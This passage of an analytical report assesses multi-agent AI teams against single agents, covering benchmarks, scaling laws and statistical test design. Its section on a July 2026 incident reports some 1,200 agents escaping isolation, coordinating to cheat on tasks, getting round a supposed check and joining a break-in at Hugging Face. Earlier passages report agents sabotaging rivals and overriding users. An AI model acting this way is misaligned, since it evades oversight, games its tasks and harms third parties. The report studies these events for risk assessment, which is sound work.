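| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens (millions) | 27 | 6.5 |
| Flaws per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |
| Flaws in the core directories | about 133 | 21 |
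| Core flaws per million tokens | about 4.9 | 3.2 |

Adjusting for tokens reduces the advantage to a factor of three. Roughly half of the flaws the coordinating agents found were also outside the core directories, the parts of each project where the independent agents were told to look. Within the core directories, the advantage is only a factor of about 1.5. Anthropic calls the two methods comparable there, and with only 21 flaws on one side, this gap could be due to chance.

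The last row is somewhat unfair to the coordinating agents, because it drops the flaws they found elsewhere but counts the tokens they used to find them. If they used half their tokens outside the core directories, their rate inside would still be 9.9. The figures leave open whether coordination helps, because the headline numbers mix its effect with those of a larger budget and a free choice of where to search. Independent agents with 27 million tokens and the same free choice would be a much better control.

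The two searches had only 12 flaws in common. The independent agents found nine that the coordinating agents had missed, despite using a quarter as many tokens. So even if the methods are equally efficient, someone who wants to find as many flaws as possible has a reason to run both.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many flaws neither method found. The coordinating agents found 12 of the independent agents' 21 flaws, or 57%. If they found the same share of all the flaws in the core directories, their 133 would imply a total of about 233. The two methods together found 142, so they would have missed about 90. The true number is probably higher, because both methods tend to find the easy flaws, which inflates the overlap.

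Anthropic describes the methods as complementary, but two runs of the same method might also find few of the same flaws when there are so many to find. Repeating each search would show how much of the difference comes from the method. The choice of model also mattered a lot, as coordinating agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

### Up to eighty agents and a bad game

Agents looking for flaws hardly depend on one another, since a flaw that one agent misses doesn't spoil another's work. They depend on one another more when building a large program. Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents twelve hours to create a text-based fantasy browser game. The agents again had separate machines and a forum, along with a shared code repository.

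Anthropic tried three prompts. The basic one told the agents to form teams and work together. The second described which teams to form, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing. The third made one agent the CEO and told the others to take assignments from it.

The prompts made little difference, and the games were bad under all of them. The games ran at speeds unsuitable for people, had incomprehensible interfaces, and were very hard to learn. The small effect of the prompts fits the weak effects of personas in smaller experiments, but it isn't strong evidence against roles, because the benefit of a useful role would be hard to detect when every game is bad.

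The five models differed in how they worked together. Anthropic measured how many pull requests, or proposed changes to the shared code, the agents merged into the main version. It also measured code sharing, the proportion of other agents' code in the files an agent worked on.

- With the oldest models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, agents worked on the same files but often abandoned changes that conflicted. Groups of 80 opened 876 and 980 pull requests and completed few of them. The share they merged also fell steeply as groups grew.
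- With Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, agents merged most of their changes, but mainly because each kept to its own files.
- With Sonnet 5, the newest of the five, agents merged most of their changes and also shared a fair amount of code.

A high merge rate can therefore mean that agents coordinate well or that they avoid one another. Neither measure shows whether the group achieved more than one agent would have. Anthropic does not report a game built by a single agent, which would be the obvious comparison.

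Copies of one model also tend to make the same choices, which limits what a larger group can add. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name. When Anthropic asked another group to build something impressive, over half the agents chose one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar problems even though they could talk to one another. In a third test, agents had to share a system that could run only a limited number of jobs. In one run, they sent it 2.4 million requests, and it accepted 117.

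### Agents that serve different people

The agents in the game experiment all had the same goal. Anthropic also tested agents with conflicting goals by telling three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. The agents didn't know about one another at first and soon began to sabotage one another's work. With Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce, while in most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 the conflict ended by force or didn't end. Mythos agents often locked the others out before agreeing to a truce, so greater ability didn't simply make agents more peaceful.

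*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) studies more ordinary conflicts and includes a single-agent control. It tests models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in four environments where simulated users have to share something, such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. In all four, the group of users did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about them, and some teams stalled as they grew.

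A single agent that hears from every user doesn't have to discover what the others want, so part of its advantage probably comes from information, as in the hidden-profile tests. Changes in organization also helped. When agents shared a budget, a designated leader and clearly stated priorities improved the results, although naming a CEO had made little difference to the games. For food orders, Paliskara and colleagues didn't let agents order until they had read their messages. This fixed more of the failed orders than rerunning them did, so the benefit didn't come only from having a second try.

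### When extra agents save time

A group of agents that is no more capable than one agent can still be useful if it finishes sooner. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, November 2026), Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues propose predicting this speedup with the theory of distributed systems, which are groups of computers that work on a shared task.

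Their starting point is Amdahl's law, a formula for the most time that extra processors can save on a fixed job. If p is the share of the work that can be divided and n is the number of agents, the job gets faster by at most a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n).

Suppose a job takes one agent ten hours and 80% of it can be divided. Ten agents still need two hours for the part that can't be divided, but they finish the other eight hours of work in 0.8 hours. The total is 2.8 hours, about 3.6 times as fast as one agent. Twenty agents would need 2.4 hours, and no number of agents could finish in less than two. This calculation assumes that agents spend no time on coordination, so real teams should usually do worse.

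Mieczkowski and colleagues tested the law on three programming projects: a mathematics library, a data analysis and a program that draws an image. Each project had 20 subtasks and came in three versions. In the highly parallel version, 18 subtasks were independent. In the mixed version, 10 were independent and 10 formed a chain in which each step depended on the one before. In the highly serial version, 16 depended on one another. Teams consisted of one to five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2, and each condition ran five times.

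For five agents, Amdahl's law gives maximum speedups of 3.6, 1.7 and 1.2 for the three versions. When the researchers assigned the subtasks in advance, the speedups followed the predicted order, with the largest on the highly parallel version and almost none on the highly serial one. On the highly parallel version, teams were typically 2.19 times faster than one agent. The GPT and Gemini teams fell clearly short of the maximum, but the Claude teams didn't.

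In a second experiment, the agents chose their own subtasks. The median speedup fell from 1.36 with assigned subtasks to 0.88, so the typical team took longer than a single agent. Agents edited the same file at the same time, overwrote finished work, or started a subtask before the one it depended on was ready. Their code failed a median of 19 tests during the work, compared with 4 for teams with assigned subtasks. They also sent more messages and had more rounds in which an agent talked but completed nothing.

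When agents choose their own subtasks, they can take over a slow agent's unfinished work, whereas with fixed assignments everyone may have to wait for that agent. The slowest agent finished a median of 1.42 seconds after the average with free choice, compared with 2.64 seconds with fixed assignments. This advantage saved far less time than the agents lost to conflicts.

The comparison favors the teams with assigned subtasks, because the researchers had already divided up the work. In practice, a person or an agent has to spend time dividing it, and the dependencies may not be clear until the work has started. The predicted maximums are also approximate, because they treat 18 independent subtasks out of 20 as 90% of the work, which is right only if all the subtasks take equally long.

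Teams that save time often use more tokens. On the highly serial projects, teams with assigned subtasks used on average 5.83 times as many tokens as a single agent and were only 1.13 times faster. When agents chose their own subtasks, token use rose with team size but speed didn't.

Amdahl's law applies to jobs of a fixed size. The search for software flaws was more open-ended because additional agents could examine more code rather than finish a set amount sooner. Mieczkowski and colleagues suggest testing other laws for work that grows with the number of agents, and for groups so large that each new member slows the rest.

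### Developers' results with current models

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports both speed and accuracy for two team designs. In one, five or ten equal agents see the whole task and exchange messages, and one of them submits the answer. The other has a lead agent and subagents, like the company's 2025 research system.

On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the team of ten equal agents scored 93.6%, 3.1 percentage points higher than the best single-agent setup. The team's share of wrong answers was about a third lower, at 6.4% compared with 9.5%. The team with a lead agent scored 2.8 points higher than a single agent limited to ten million tokens.

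This comparison is fairer than the one Anthropic published for its 2025 system, which didn't control for token use. Each agent in the new teams had a limit of one million tokens, so a team of ten could apparently use as many as the single agent. But equal limits again didn't lead to equal spending, since Anthropic also reports that costs rose with the number of agents and that teams reached a given score faster but at a higher cost.

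Five agents were reportedly 5.6 times faster than the single agent with ten million tokens, and ten agents were 5.9 times faster. Under Amdahl's law, five agents can't be more than five times faster on the same work. The work probably differed, because the single agent could spend up to ten million tokens in sequence, while each team member had to stop after one million. Anthropic also calculated these times from token counts and tool use instead of measuring them with a clock. This removes the effect of busy servers, but the results may differ from what users experience.

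On ProgramBench, agents have to recreate a program from its finished version and its documentation. A team of five reached an average of 60% of hidden tests passed 2.2 times faster than one agent. By Amdahl's law, five agents with no coordination overhead would achieve the same speedup if 68% of the work could be done in parallel. The design with a lead agent had the highest final score. Each agent could use a million tokens, so the team's limit was five times the single agent's. Anthropic attributes the faster progress to parallel work and more tokens.

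An independent test of newer models found smaller benefits. OpenAI and Anthropic now offer built-in modes in which a lead agent delegates work to subagents. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared these teams with single agents on Vibe Code Bench, a test of building web applications. The comparison used GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each at medium and maximum reasoning effort. Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents, and scores differed significantly in only one of the four comparisons, GPT-6 Sol at medium effort. Vals AI recommends considering higher reasoning effort as an alternative to a team.

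A more favourable result comes from mathematics. In *The New Science of Managing Agents*, Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol on 23 of the hardest problems in the ArXivMath benchmark. Independent agents solved 8 problems (35%), a team of four solved 13 (57%), and a group organized in phases solved 18 (78%). The five-problem gap between the independent agents and the team of four could be due to chance, but the ten-problem gap between the independent agents and the phased group is hard to explain that way.

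Lattimer and colleagues say that agents tend to settle on one line of reasoning. Their system makes agents explore alternatives and has a team check each promising answer. This could help a single model too, since one agent can also start over several times and check its answers. The researchers would need a linearization control, in which one model plays every role, to credit the gain to teamwork. The independent agents also started at a disadvantage if the problems counted as the hardest because this model had failed on them before.

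### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

The largest known example of agents organizing themselves occurred outside an experiment and led to the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity tasks and intended to keep them isolated. It later let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, study what happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files within a few days, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

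The agents clearly coordinated. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they worked together on ways to cheat. One agent coordinated several projects and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work traceable to it. Agents passed on notes before their runs ended, developed rules for holding or vetoing actions, and began signing messages so others could verify the sender.

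The coordination also failed at times. One agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and then went ahead. The group also spent much of its effort getting around a check that OpenAI had apparently never put in place. More communication didn't correct the belief that the check existed, and may have helped to spread it.

METR's summary says the agents reached milestones they "could not have achieved working on their own". The main text is more cautious and says that even long-running agents of similar ability "likely would not" have reached them. The best support for the claim is that some agents ran experiments that risked or ended their own runs. An agent working alone would have had no use for such experiments, because the results could help only agents that were still running. The records also show agents building on others' discoveries, tools and files, so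 the group did more than collect separate attempts.

However, a group of this size can produce rare successes just by making many attempts. A hypothetical example separates the effect of group size from that of communication. Suppose a project needs two discoveries, and each of 1,200 agents has an independent 0.5% chance of making each one.

- Without communication, one agent has to make both discoveries. The chance that at least one of the 1,200 does so is about 3%.
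- With communication, different agents can make the two discoveries. The group then gets both with a probability of over 99%.
- A single agent that could make 1,200 independent attempts at each discovery would also get both with a probability of over 99%, but it would need much longer.

Agents that communicate can thus do much better than isolated agents, even if one agent with the whole group's budget could eventually match them. Lorge and Solomon's two-stage model of group problem-solving works the same way. In practice, repeated attempts by one agent may be too similar to count as independent, but so may attempts by copies of one model.

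Two comparisons are therefore missing. Running the same agents on the same tasks without communication would show how much communication added. Giving one agent the group's total budget, a lasting record of its work and the chance to restart after a failed experiment would show whether the task needed a group. METR acknowledges that the difficulty of the milestones is hard to judge without further experiments. It also says some of the coordination may have distracted the agents, who never reached their main goal during the period it studied.

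It is also unclear how spontaneous the cooperation was. One researcher told METR that the agents had received training in collaborating with other agents in certain situations, which might explain why they accepted assignments so readily, but METR didn't investigate this.

METR's account is also limited because the records were too long for people to read in full. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, and relied heavily on agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. They warn that these agents made mistakes and may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the group was. The reported number of messages and main events are more reliable than judgments about what the group could do that one agent couldn't.

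Outsiders can't easily run the missing comparisons, because about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that METR could not test and OpenAI has since deactivated.

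## How to run a convincing test

To run a convincing test, researchers need to plan for rival explanations, such as a larger budget or a lucky sample, before they collect results. The order of the steps matters because the claim determines the controls, and the controls determine how much data the test needs.

### State the claim

A testable claim names the task, the opponent, the budget and the smallest gain that would matter. For example, "on new competition problems, this team's accuracy is at least three percentage points higher than its best member's at the same cost". A vague claim such as "our team shows collective intelligence" can hardly fail a test, because some comparison will nearly always favour the team. Writing the specific claim down before testing prevents researchers from running several comparisons and then building the claim around the one that worked.

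The wording of the claim also determines which control matters most. A buyer who wants to know whether a team is worth its price can compare it with the best alternative at that price, without explaining any difference. Testing whether discussion helps requires running the same agents without it. Testing whether the team solves problems beyond any member's reach requires comparing it with its best member on the same budget, and with a routing oracle that draws on as many independent answers as the team generates.

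### Choose controls

Each control in the table keeps part of the team and removes the rest. If a control does as well as the full team, the part it removed was probably unnecessary.

| Control | What it keeps | What a tie suggests |
|---|---|---|
| One well-prompted agent | Task, tools and information | One agent is enough |
| Repeated samples with a vote or verifier | The team's budget | More attempts explain the gain |
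| Linearization | Roles, phases and budget | One model can play every role |
| Homogeneous team (copies of one model) | Roles, phases and separate agents | The team doesn't need different models |
| Agents that can't communicate | Models, prompts, budget and final selection | Messages add nothing |
| Messages with irrelevant content | Everything except relevant messages | The content of the messages adds nothing |

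A vote works when answers are short and easy to match. For programs or proofs, the sampling control needs a verifier, a program or model that checks each candidate. If the team has its own way of selecting an answer, the control should use it too. In the experiments by Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues, the team's judge read a short written justification for each candidate and listed specific errors. If several candidates had no errors, it took the most common answer among them. The sampling control took a plain vote over ten answers, so part of the team's lead may come from better selection. Giving the same judge ten answers from one model, each with a written justification, would show how large that part is.

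Few laboratories have the resources to run all six controls. For a claim about ability, linearization is a good first choice because it was the strongest single-model control for both teams tested.

### Match the budget

Matching budgets prevents researchers from mistaking the effect of extra computation for an effect of teamwork. The right unit depends on the question.

- *Tokens* show how much text a system processes. They work best when all systems use the same model, because a token from a large model can take many times as much computation as one from a small model.
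- *Money* answers a buyer's question about which system gives better results for the same bill. Prices change, so the report should include the token counts and the price list.
- *Arithmetic operations* answer the scientific question of whether a team makes better use of computation. Outsiders can usually estimate them only for open models.
- *Elapsed time* shows which system finishes first. It matters to anyone with a deadline, including an attacker who wants to exploit a flaw before its owner fixes it.

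Money is harder to measure than it seems. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, recalculated the cost of agents on a public leaderboard with the formula

C = (I − R − W)p_I + R·p_R + W·p_W + O·p_O.

I is the total number of input tokens, R the number read from a cache, W the number written to it and O the number of output tokens. Each p is the price of the corresponding kind of token. One run had a published cost of $489.29 but a recalculated cost of $41.76. The difference came mainly from how the leaderboard had accounted for cached text. Even the corrected figures leave out hosting, external tools and human review. For a team that learns its strategies, researchers should report the one-time cost of learning separately from the cost per problem.

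A comparison at one budget can mislead, since Tran and Kiela found that the ranking of single agents and teams changed between 100 and 1,000 thinking tokens. Researchers should run each system at several budgets and plot its score against the tokens it actually used. An agent that stops before its limit can use the remaining tokens to generate more samples.

Such curves also help distinguish efficiency from ability. Suppose a team scores 70% with 100,000 tokens. If a single agent reaches 70% with 250,000, the team uses fewer tokens but shows no ability that the single agent lacks. If the single agent levels off at 66% however many tokens it uses, the case for a new ability is much stronger.

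### Tune every system equally

To keep unequal effort on prompts from deciding the result, researchers can set aside some development problems, make the same number of attempts to improve each system's prompts on them, and freeze everything before the test. That number should include attempts to adjust model settings, such as reasoning effort, and to match the answer format the scoring program expects.

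Giving a control the team's tuned procedure does not tune the control itself. Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues gave linearization and the homogeneous team the exact strategies the mixed team had learned. This isolates the effect of having different models, but it favours the mixed team, since at least one strategy was built around a particular member's errors. The search for the mathematics strategies could try up to 18 candidates on each of 15 training problems, or 270 in all. To be equally tuned, a single model would need its own search of that size.

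### Remove components one at a time and in combination

Ablations prevent researchers from crediting a gain to the wrong component. These invented scores show why overlapping components also have to be removed together:

| | Detailed instructions | Brief instructions |
|---|---|---|
| With personas | 70 | 69 |
| Without personas | 69 | 60 |

Removing either the personas or the detailed instructions costs one point, but removing both costs ten.

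The effect of one component can also depend on another. Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues tested copies of one model with the learned strategies and different models with the starting procedure, but they don't report results for copies of one model with the starting procedure. Without those results, readers can't tell whether learning helps teams of different models more than it helps copies of one model.

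Testing every combination of four components takes 16 versions of the team, so researchers may have to test only combinations of components that they expect to interact. When they remove an agent, they should let the remaining agents use its computing budget. Otherwise the ablation also measures the effect of less computation.

### Blinded rating of open-ended work

Reports, designs and research ideas have no answer key, so someone has to judge them. In a blinded rating, the judges aren't told which system produced the work. This prevents their expectations about teams from affecting the scores, but only if they can't guess the source from the text.

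*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) is a good example to follow. The researchers had human experts and an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet each propose ideas about ways of prompting language models, then compared the two sets.

1. Each of 49 researchers chose one of seven topics and wrote an idea. The agent produced an idea on the same topic, so neither side could benefit from choosing more exciting topics.
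2. Both sides followed the same instructions and a template with fields for the problem, method, experiments and a fallback plan.
3. A language model rewrote all the ideas in the same style. The first author checked that every human idea kept its content.
4. A group of 79 researchers wrote 298 blind reviews, and nobody reviewed their own idea. They scored novelty, excitement, feasibility, expected effectiveness and overall quality from 1 to 10, with a definition for each score.

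The reviewers rated the agent's ideas as significantly more novel and slightly less feasible, but the study was too small to establish whether the difference in feasibility was real.

To test the rewriting, Si and colleagues asked experts to tell the agent's ideas from the human ones, and the experts were right 50% of the time. This check is simple and valuable, but a small trial can miss a moderate difference. With 40 guesses, for example, a 50% result would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 65%.

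The same design works for comparing a team with a single agent. Here the rewriting should remove role names, mentions of a discussion and large differences in length. A model outside the team should do the rewriting, and a person should check that it hasn't corrected errors, because corrections would help the weaker system. If clear writing is part of the claim, other raters can score the original texts.

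Raters may become stricter or more tired as they go, so every rater should see work from both systems in random order. If raters compare two texts directly, each system's text should come first in half of the comparisons.

### Agreement between raters

Researchers should measure how well raters agree before they look at which system won. Cohen's kappa is a common measure for verdicts:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

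If two raters each prefer the team half the time, they agree on 50% of pairs by chance. If they agree on 70%, kappa is 0.4. Low agreement can mean that the criteria are vague or that the task is a matter of taste.

More raters make the average score more reliable. If the scores of two raters have a correlation of r, the average of k raters has a reliability of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

If the correlation between raters is r = 0.3, the reliability of their average score is 0.46 with two raters, 0.63 with four and 0.77 with eight. Si and colleagues had only about two reviews per idea, so their scores for individual ideas were probably much less reliable than their averages for whole groups.

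Several reviews of one piece of work also don't count as several pieces of work. This made a large difference in the follow-up study.

### Testing whether the ideas work

A persuasive idea can still fail when someone tries it. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang had researchers carry out some of the ideas. They randomly assigned each participant an idea from their preferred topics, without revealing its source. Forty-three people completed a project and wrote a short paper, working an average of 103 hours. Then 58 experts reviewed the papers and code, also without knowing the source of the ideas. The table gives average scores on a scale of 1 to 10.

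| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Agent's ideas, before | Agent's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The agent's ideas lost their lead, and their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on all four measures. The human ideas ended up significantly better on excitement, effectiveness and overall quality if all 181 reviews are treated as independent, but no significant difference remains if each of the 43 projects is treated as one observation. Counting by project is sounder because the four or five reviews of a project all depend on the same idea and the same person's work. If reviews of the same project had a correlation of 0.3, the 181 reviews would provide only as much information as about 92 independent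 ones.

The study has weaknesses. Of the 66 people who started, 23 didn't finish, mostly for personal reasons. Participants spent an average of 94 hours on the agent's ideas and 113 on human ideas, which may have affected the results. The study still gives a strong reason not to rely on ratings of proposals alone. A team with several critics might learn to remove visible weaknesses from a proposal without making it more likely to work. Where a full trial is too expensive, researchers can carry out a random sample of each system's proposals.

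### Biases of model judges

Language models are much cheaper judges than experts, but irrelevant features of a text can influence their judgments. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff tested this in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) using CALM, Ye and colleagues' 2025 set of bias tests. They had a judge compare two answers, then changed one irrelevant feature and asked again. Because a judge's choices also vary at random, they sent the original prompts twice and subtracted the changes that repetition alone produced.

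Position bias has nearly disappeared from recent general-purpose models. For five models from 2026, swapping the order of the two answers changed at most 6 more verdicts in 100 than repeating the same comparison did. For two older models, the differences were 37 and 21. All eight models built specifically to return a decision instead of text still showed the bias.

Other biases remain. All five recent general-purpose models switched away from a better answer when it was padded with extra words. Emotional language and invented citations also changed verdicts. On questions with definite answers, the models picked the better response 94% to 98% of the time before such changes and 77% to 84% of the time after them. Lukassen and colleagues caution that some of the rewriting may have made answers less clear, in which case a changed verdict could be reasonable.

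Some judge models prefer longer answers, while others prefer shorter ones. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), where a positive score means a preference for longer answers, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.40, while GPT-4o was nearly neutral at −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter answers at −0.12. Teams often write longer reports than single agents, so the choice of judge could determine which scores higher.

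A judge may also favour its own work. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that models that judge images as well as text tended to score their own answers higher. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) warns that such preferences can extend to whole families of models. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that telling a judge who wrote an answer biases its verdict, although Lukassen and colleagues found no such bias from model names in the five recent general-purpose models they tested.

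The judge that scores the experiment should come from outside the team, and preferably from another developer. A judge that picks the team's final answer is part of the team, so its tokens count toward the team's budget. Researchers should hide all labels, show the judge each pair of answers in both orders, and count a split verdict as a tie. They can also send some pairs twice to measure random changes in the verdicts, and pad some answers to check the effect of length. They should compare a sample of the judge's verdicts with those of human experts. In a study by Si and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly guessed which of two conference submissions had been accepted 71.4% of the time. But when the first author picked the 49 best of the agent's ideas, only 17 matched the model's choices.

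### How many problems a test needs

A system that solves a share p of n independent problems has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / n).

If a system scores 60% on 30 problems, the standard error is about 9 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 42% to 78%, which is far too wide to detect most differences between systems.

To detect a true difference δ with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, a test needs about

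n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / δ²

problems. The variance depends on the design. If the two systems answer different problems and both score around 60%, it is 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.48. A difference of 3 points then requires about 4,200 problems for each system.

If both systems answer the same problems, researchers can score each problem as 1 if only the team is right, −1 if only the single agent is right, and 0 otherwise. Suppose exactly one of them is right on 15% of problems and the mean score is 0.03. The variance is then 0.15 − 0.03² = 0.149, and the test needs only about 1,300 problems. The 15% figure is realistic, since exactly one of Tran and Kiela's single agent and sequential team was right on 13% of questions with Qwen3 and 17% with Gemini Flash.

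| True difference | Different problems, per system | Same problems, exactly one right on 15% | Same problems, exactly one right on 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 4,200 | 1,300 | 2,600 |
| 5 points | 1,500 | 460 | 930 |
| 10 points | 380 | 110 | 230 |

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found a similar advantage on a public leaderboard, where testing both systems on the same problems typically reduced the number of problems needed by a factor of 2.15. Even so, 11 of the 40 comparisons used too few problems to reliably detect a gap of the reported size. Kotawala also warns against the common shortcut of taking the number a standard calculator gives for separate groups and multiplying it by one minus the correlation between their scores. With several popular tools, this gives only half the number of problems needed.

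Small tests also usually miss small improvements. Even if the team spoils none of the single agent's correct answers, it has to correct at least six errors for the result to be significant at the 0.05 level. An exact test gives p = 0.0625 for five corrections and p = 0.031 for six. On a test of 30 problems, six corrections is an improvement of 20 percentage points. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) calculates that a test with 60 tasks would detect a true improvement of 5 points only 7.9% of the time, and that detecting it reliably would take 157 tasks. Those figures also assume that no correct answers are spoiled.

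A difference that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that two systems perform equally well. To support that conclusion, researchers can decide in advance how large a difference would matter, for example 3 points, and check whether the whole confidence interval for the difference lies between −3 and 3.

### Repeated runs and related problems

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes prediction noise, which arises because a model's answers to the same question vary, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Running each system several times with different random seeds reduces only prediction noise.

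Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an example in which a model's chances of solving different problems are spread evenly between 0 and 1. By Miller's formula, one run on 30 such problems has a standard error of 9.1 points, and averaging three runs lowers it to 6.8. More runs can't lower it below 5.3 points, which is the figure researchers would report after only three runs if they wrongly counted them as 90 separate problems.

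Related test problems cause the same kind of mistake. For example, questions about the same passage tend to be easy or hard together. Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error on the reading test DROP. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. The paper also describes how to check an analysis by running the whole comparison on two sets of outputs from the same system. If significant differences appear much more than 5% of the time, the analysis is faulty.

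If a team learns its prompts or strategies, at least some repetitions should include the learning, since a single search may have succeeded by luck. The report should give the results of every run, not just the best. Reducing the models' randomness is a poor substitute for repetition. Miller advises against it because it changes the behaviour being tested and can even increase the variation between questions.

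### Many comparisons

A study that compares five team designs with a single agent on four benchmarks makes 20 comparisons. If the teams truly performed no differently from the single agent and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 64%.

With 20 comparisons, the simplest correction divides 5% by 20, so each comparison needs a p-value below 0.0025. Holm's method is less strict: it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first one that fails. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false results among those reported as significant. The software described in *evalci* (2026) applies these corrections to all the comparisons, so users can't choose a favourable few first.

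Correcting for multiple comparisons increases the required sample. With 20 comparisons and the simplest correction, detecting the 3-point difference on shared problems takes about 2,500 problems instead of 1,300. Naming one main comparison in advance and treating the rest as exploration is often better.

Significance testing can substantially change how real rankings are read. Srinivasan and Menzies ordered agents on seven benchmarks by cost and kept only those that scored higher than every cheaper agent. Moving from each agent to the next most expensive gave 35 apparent improvements, but only eight were statistically significant after correction. On one software benchmark with 48 shared tasks, an agent costing $34.16 scored 14.6 points below the leader, which cost $170.78, and the gap was not significant.

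### Contamination and preregistration

If models saw the test problems in training, they may remember the answers. This can hide a real difference between a team and a single agent, because a team can't improve on an agent that already knows the answer. It can also make a mixed team appear to reason well when it is just following the only member that has seen the problems. On tasks with web access, a team that runs more searches is also more likely to find a published answer.

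The best protection against models having already seen the answers is to use problems written after their training data ended. Otherwise, researchers can reword questions, as Tran and Kiela did, or change the numbers in them. Bertalanič and Fortuna also shuffled the multiple-choice options so that a preference for a particular letter would not look like agreement between agents. For tasks with web access, researchers should check the search logs for the answers.

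Preregistration means publishing the plan before collecting the results. For a team experiment, the plan should include the claim, the main comparison, the budgets, the number of problems and runs, and the rules for excluding failed runs. This prevents researchers from choosing a favourable analysis afterwards, whether or not they mean to. Si and colleagues registered the execution study and reported that they couldn't confirm their registered hypothesis about a difference in final scores, although the change in scores was clear. Readers who saw only the clear result would get a more favourable impression of the evidence.

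### A checklist

Suppose a company claims that five personas running on one model (an epidemiologist, a nurse, a statistician, an economist and a critic) show "collective intelligence" in planning hospital infection control. The team answered 34 of 50 case questions correctly, and a single agent answered 29 correctly. A model judge preferred the team's written plans in 35 of the 50 cases.

| Check | What the company did | What a convincing test would do |
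|---|---|---|
| Claim | Named no opponent, budget or minimum gain | Claim at least 5 points more than one agent at equal cost |
| Controls | Made one call with a short prompt | Add a well-prompted agent, repeated samples, linearization and agents that can't communicate |
| Information | Gave only the team a database of guidelines | Give every system the database |
| Budget | Used 40,000 tokens per case for the team and 5,000 for the single agent | Run both at several budgets and report tokens, cost and time |
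| Tuning | Spent three weeks on the team and an hour on the single agent | Allow equal attempts on separate problems, then freeze all prompts |
| Personas | Never removed them | Delete them or replace them with neutral text of equal length, with and without the separate jobs |
| Sample | Used 50 questions | Use about 460 to 930 shared questions to detect 5 points |
| Runs | Reported the best of three | Report every run and don't count repeats as new questions |
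| Comparisons | Tried four team designs and reported one | Name the main comparison first and correct the others |
| Judge | Used the team's own model and always showed the team's longer plan first | Use an outside judge in both orders, plus clinicians who see plans in a common style |
| Outcome | Measured only how good the plans seemed | Test a sample of plans on past outbreaks or in a trial |
| Contamination | Took the questions from published textbooks | Write new cases |
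| Registration | Published no plan | Register the plan before the test |

The lead of five questions would not be significant even if the team had correctly answered every question the single agent got right. The judge's preference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could come entirely from the length, order or familiar style of the plans.

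## What the results mean for risk assessment

Someone assessing a model's risks can't ignore an agent team just because it does no better than a single agent at the same price, though a company choosing between products can. An attacker may have a much larger budget than the tests allowed and doesn't care whether success comes from teamwork or from repeated attempts.

### How developers decide that a model is dangerous

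Leading developers describe in advance which abilities would call for stronger safeguards, then test new models for them. In the first version of Anthropic's policy, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, each capability level came with required mitigations, and the company promised to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. California, New York and the European Union have since built on such frameworks in their laws.

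Testers see only what a model did with particular prompts, tools and budget, so a failure can mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers didn't bring it out. Better elicitation reduces this uncertainty but can't remove it. According to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI therefore treats the result of any one-time elicitation as a lower bound. A test with one agent and a small budget may set that bound very low.

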